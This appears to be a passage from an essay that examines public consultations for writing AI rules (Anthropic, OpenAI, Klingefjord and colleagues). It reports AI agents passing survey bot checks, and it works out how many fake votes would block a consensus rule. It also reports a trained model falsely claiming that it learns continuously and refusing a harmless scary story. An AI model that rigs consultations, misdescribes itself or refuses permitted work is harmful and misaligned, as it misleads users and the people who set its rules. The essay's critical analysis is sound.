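Baum argues that designers have to decide who has standing, how to measure people's views and how to combine them. In an organised consultation, they can at least make these decisions openly. They choose whom to ask, set the question and publish the rule for counting the answers, instead of taking whatever the public posts.

In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, asked about a thousand Americans to write rules for an AI. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which had run other public consultations on AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the exercise in detail. The exercise builds on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a list of written principles, called a constitution. A model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose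 the response that is least threatening or aggressive". These choices serve as preference data.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a different design, in which participants judge which of two values is wiser.

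| Consultation | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Vote on short rules and propose new ones | 75 principles and a model trained on them |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 US adults | Describe a value to a chatbot, then compare other people's values | A ranked network of 85 values |

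### Who gets an invitation

Anthropic chose to consult a representative sample of American adults rather than advertise on social media or ask groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning to spread the word. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited the participants by age, gender, income and region. PureSpectrum's tools didn't track race, so the researchers couldn't balance the sample on it.

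People also had to answer two multiple-choice screening questions. Only those who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family, and had read news about it, could take part. In pilots without this filter, people submitted spam or nonsense. One contribution began, "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one".

Huang and colleagues assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product haven't both read an article about it and discussed it at home. The filter probably removed many careless respondents, but it also excluded people who knew little about AI and would still be affected by it.

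OpenAI recruited more widely, though about a third of its participants lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English, which probably favoured more educated people in countries such as Mexico and Japan.

### Are the respondents real people?

The American consultations relied on survey companies to supply real people. Anthropic used PureSpectrum, and Klingefjord and colleagues used Prolific. Such a company acts as a trusted seed, since every later count depends on its checks.

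Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested how well such checks work against an AI agent that fills in surveys. The agent solved logic puzzles, followed instructions and got past "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to be hard for people and easy for machines, so that a good answer gives the machine away. The abstract, as reproduced in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), gives a success rate of 99.8 per cent. According to the study, as quoted in Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025), an operator could "trivially" program such agents to bias a survey's results.

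AI agents can distort a consultation even if their operator only wants the fee for taking part. The survey company Verasight points out in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that these agents don't answer substantive questions as people do.

Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, though that doesn't make them wrong. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study, also with authors from Prolific, that found chatbots had not yet infiltrated survey data. An outside researcher, Natalia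 Pinzón, called the study "rigorous" but thought that coordinated human fraud was part of a broader problem.

There is good evidence of human fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in which people share tips for getting into paid surveys and buy and sell worker accounts on MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money.

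A low rate of AI responses in ordinary surveys is only weak evidence that a consultation setting rules for a widely used chatbot will also have few, because an attacker has more to gain than a survey fee. Westwood's warning concerns unsupervised online research, so one defence is to have staff meet or call the participants. Organisers could also invite people by post or check identity documents. These measures cost more and exclude some people who have no fixed address or papers. They also don't stop a real person from reading the questions to a chatbot and copying its answers.

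### What people are asked

Anthropic's web page invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The researchers supplied 21 examples of suitable rules, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. In pilots without examples, participants had often been confused.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that these examples made a material difference, since they were a small part of the 275 statements left after moderation. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, nearly word for word or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine were among the seven that Anthropic's constitution had inspired. Anthropic's original post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists a principle on human rights as an example of how the public's rules resembled the company's, but that principle was one of the researchers' examples.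 The participants endorsed it, but some of the roughly 50 per cent overlap between the two constitutions came from Anthropic.

People can also easily accept a general rule without agreeing on what it means. One winning principle was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which gives a model almost no guidance. OpenAI avoided this problem by asking participants to rank four possible answers to a particular request and explain their ranking. These rankings reveal more about what people want in a given case, but OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the answers, so participants had less chance to raise a subject the company had overlooked.

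### Moderation as a decision about standing

Participants in Anthropic's consultation submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded or technically impossible, as well as statements about what the product could do rather than how it should behave. Many of the 852 removed statements were duplicates, so the total doesn't show how many distinct opinions were removed.

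Removing a statement is a decision about standing. Its author can still vote on other people's proposals, but the view cannot become a rule. Few people would object to removing nonsense. Excluding hateful statements is a moral choice, and probably a sound one, but it means the public did not decide everything. The moderators kept at least one controversial statement, which opposed training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lost the vote.

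Other removals are harder to defend. One participant wanted to keep people with criminal records from using AI. This is a harsh view about who should have access to a technology, but other participants could have rejected it. Another wrote, "The AI should report illegal activity", which the moderators removed because a chatbot of the time couldn't report anything. A model that can send email could, so it would be useful now to know whether the public thinks it should.

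The researchers then merged similar statements, for example by turning ten statements about objectivity into four principles. This stopped an idea from gaining weight just because many people had typed it, but Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion.

An interviewer can also remove part of someone's view. In a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 asked participants how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then summarised what mattered to them on a "values card". One participant answered that abortion was murder. After several questions, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

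The participant accepted this only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". The participant objected again, then agreed to the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The card contains no such limit, and it went into the network of values that the researchers want to use to train models in general. Klingefjord and his co-authors present this conversation as a success because it turned a slogan into a personal value, but it also replaced an intolerant view with a tolerant one that the participant had rejected twice.

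### Counting votes across groups

Anthropic's participants voted through Polis, an open-source platform for large discussions, by marking each statement "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Polis sorted them into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus, a form of bridging:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A rule accepted by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.74, while a rule accepted by 95 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B scores 0.71. The second rule has slightly more support overall, at about 88 per cent, because group A was almost twice as large as group B. But the cut-off was 0.723, so only the first rule would have entered the constitution.

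The researchers set that cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and feared that their training method might fail on a very different one. The support a public rule needed therefore depended on how many ideas Anthropic's document contained, not on a judgment about what level of agreement was fair.

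*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is partly right because, as on Community Notes, a minority too small to form a group has little protection, and a rule that 5 per cent of each group strongly oppose can score 0.90. But a bare majority is not enough to pass a rule, and a group that Polis identifies can block one.

The rule also leaves out what people most disagree about. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support in both groups, so the model had no public rule for choosing between them. Most of the remaining statements were much less divisive. The shares agreeing and disagreeing with a typical one differed by about 75 percentage points.

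An attacker would need fewer fake votes to block a rule than to add one. Suppose 90 per cent of each group accept a rule, which gives it a score of 0.81. If the participants' 38,252 votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, about 49 of the votes on this rule would have come from group B. Six fake members of that group could bring the score below the cut-off by voting against the rule. To add a rule that only 70 per cent of each group accept, an attacker would need about 140 fake votes in favour, roughly the number of real votes on that rule.

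### Can a vote find the wiser value?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people's values improve as they learn, and that keeping only what most people already accept ignores those who have learned most. Their method therefore assesses whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with something else important.

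GPT-4 writes a short story about somebody who moves from one value to another, such as a parent who wanted to instil discipline but comes to think that curiosity leads to more growth. Participants then say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw a link from the old value to the new one. They call the resulting network a moral graph and rank its values with PageRank, treating the links between values like links between websites.

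PageRank lets a value inherit support. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than five other values, and judge value D wiser than A. In a simple count of links, A wins by five to one. With PageRank's usual settings, if each of the five starts with 0.15, A and D score

A = 0.15 + 0.85 × 5 × 0.15 = 0.79

D = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.79 = 0.82

D comes first because it beat A, which had beaten the others. This could help an insight that few people thought of but many recognise when they see it. It also means that one badly written story about A and D could decide the winner.

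Klingefjord and his co-authors claim that this method can rank experts' values highly without anyone naming the experts in advance. To test this, they treated women who had considered an abortion as experts on the question about abortion. They used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants mentioned such an experience. These conversations produced 20 values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of the conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

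This is thin evidence for a large claim, because it concerns one value on one question, and about 47 of the 60 conversations led to other values. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card had once expected to have an abortion, so she probably counts as an expert too, but other people placed a different religious value above hers. "Informed Autonomy" may have risen because most people already liked it, so a stronger test would compare how far the experts' values rose with how far everyone else's did.

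The method also asks people without the experience to recognise the wisdom of those who have it, which is the credentials problem again. GPT-4 may have swayed their judgements, because the researchers told it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A fairer procedure would show half the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. The researchers report only one small cycle in the graph (a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the last), but this isn't strong evidence that people agreed. The graph had 100 links among 85 values, less than 3 per cent of the possible pairs, so there were few chances for a contradiction.

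Participants liked the process. When the researchers showed them where their value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. An appendix describes what seems to be the same figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think their value lost fairly and still believe it was the better one.

### From public rules to a trained model

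Anthropic trained two versions of a small Claude model that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability, which the public's rules had emphasised.

Paid raters found the two versions about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the company's version scored 22 Elo points higher, a small gap that means raters would prefer it in about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference barely significant, while Anthropic had reported no significant difference.

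The researchers also tried prompts designed to bring out differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version answered no and explained the evidence, while the company's version declined to give a view. The public's preference for facts was useful here. But participants had also voted for a rule against scary responses, and the public version refused to tell a scary story about death.

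Another rule favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public version answered that it was designed to learn continuously and got smarter with more data. The company's version answered, more accurately, that its training was over and conversations didn't change it. The participants presumably wanted an AI that improves, but training on their rule may instead have produced one that claims to improve. The public constitution also included a rule about honesty, but nobody had asked participants which rule should take priority in a conflict.

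These examples come from a few chosen prompts, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. So a participant whose rule passed every stage still couldn't know how much that rule had changed the model.

OpenAI faced a similar problem in deciding whether the public agreed with its Model Spec. It had a reasoning model rank the same four answers according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which it acknowledges probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some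 of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Spec, and having the model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much.

Researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. The reviewers considered the company's safety policy and product plans, as well as risks that participants hadn't seen, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. Internal review is sensible where a popular rule would be dangerous, but it gave participants only an advisory role. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

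### What changed in deployed models

The model that Anthropic trained on the public's constitution was an experiment, but Anthropic later used one idea from the project in a product. In 2024 it added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. OpenAI announced changes to the Model Spec, but its report doesn't include a test of whether they altered a model's behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues published their results before training any model on the graph.

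The documents that such consultations feed into have also changed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic's new constitution explains the reasons behind its principles, whereas earlier versions listed standalone rules. Anthropic calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave. Votes on one-line rules are hard to fit into such a document because they don't record why people agreed. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. The written reasons it collected with people's rankings would be easier to use.
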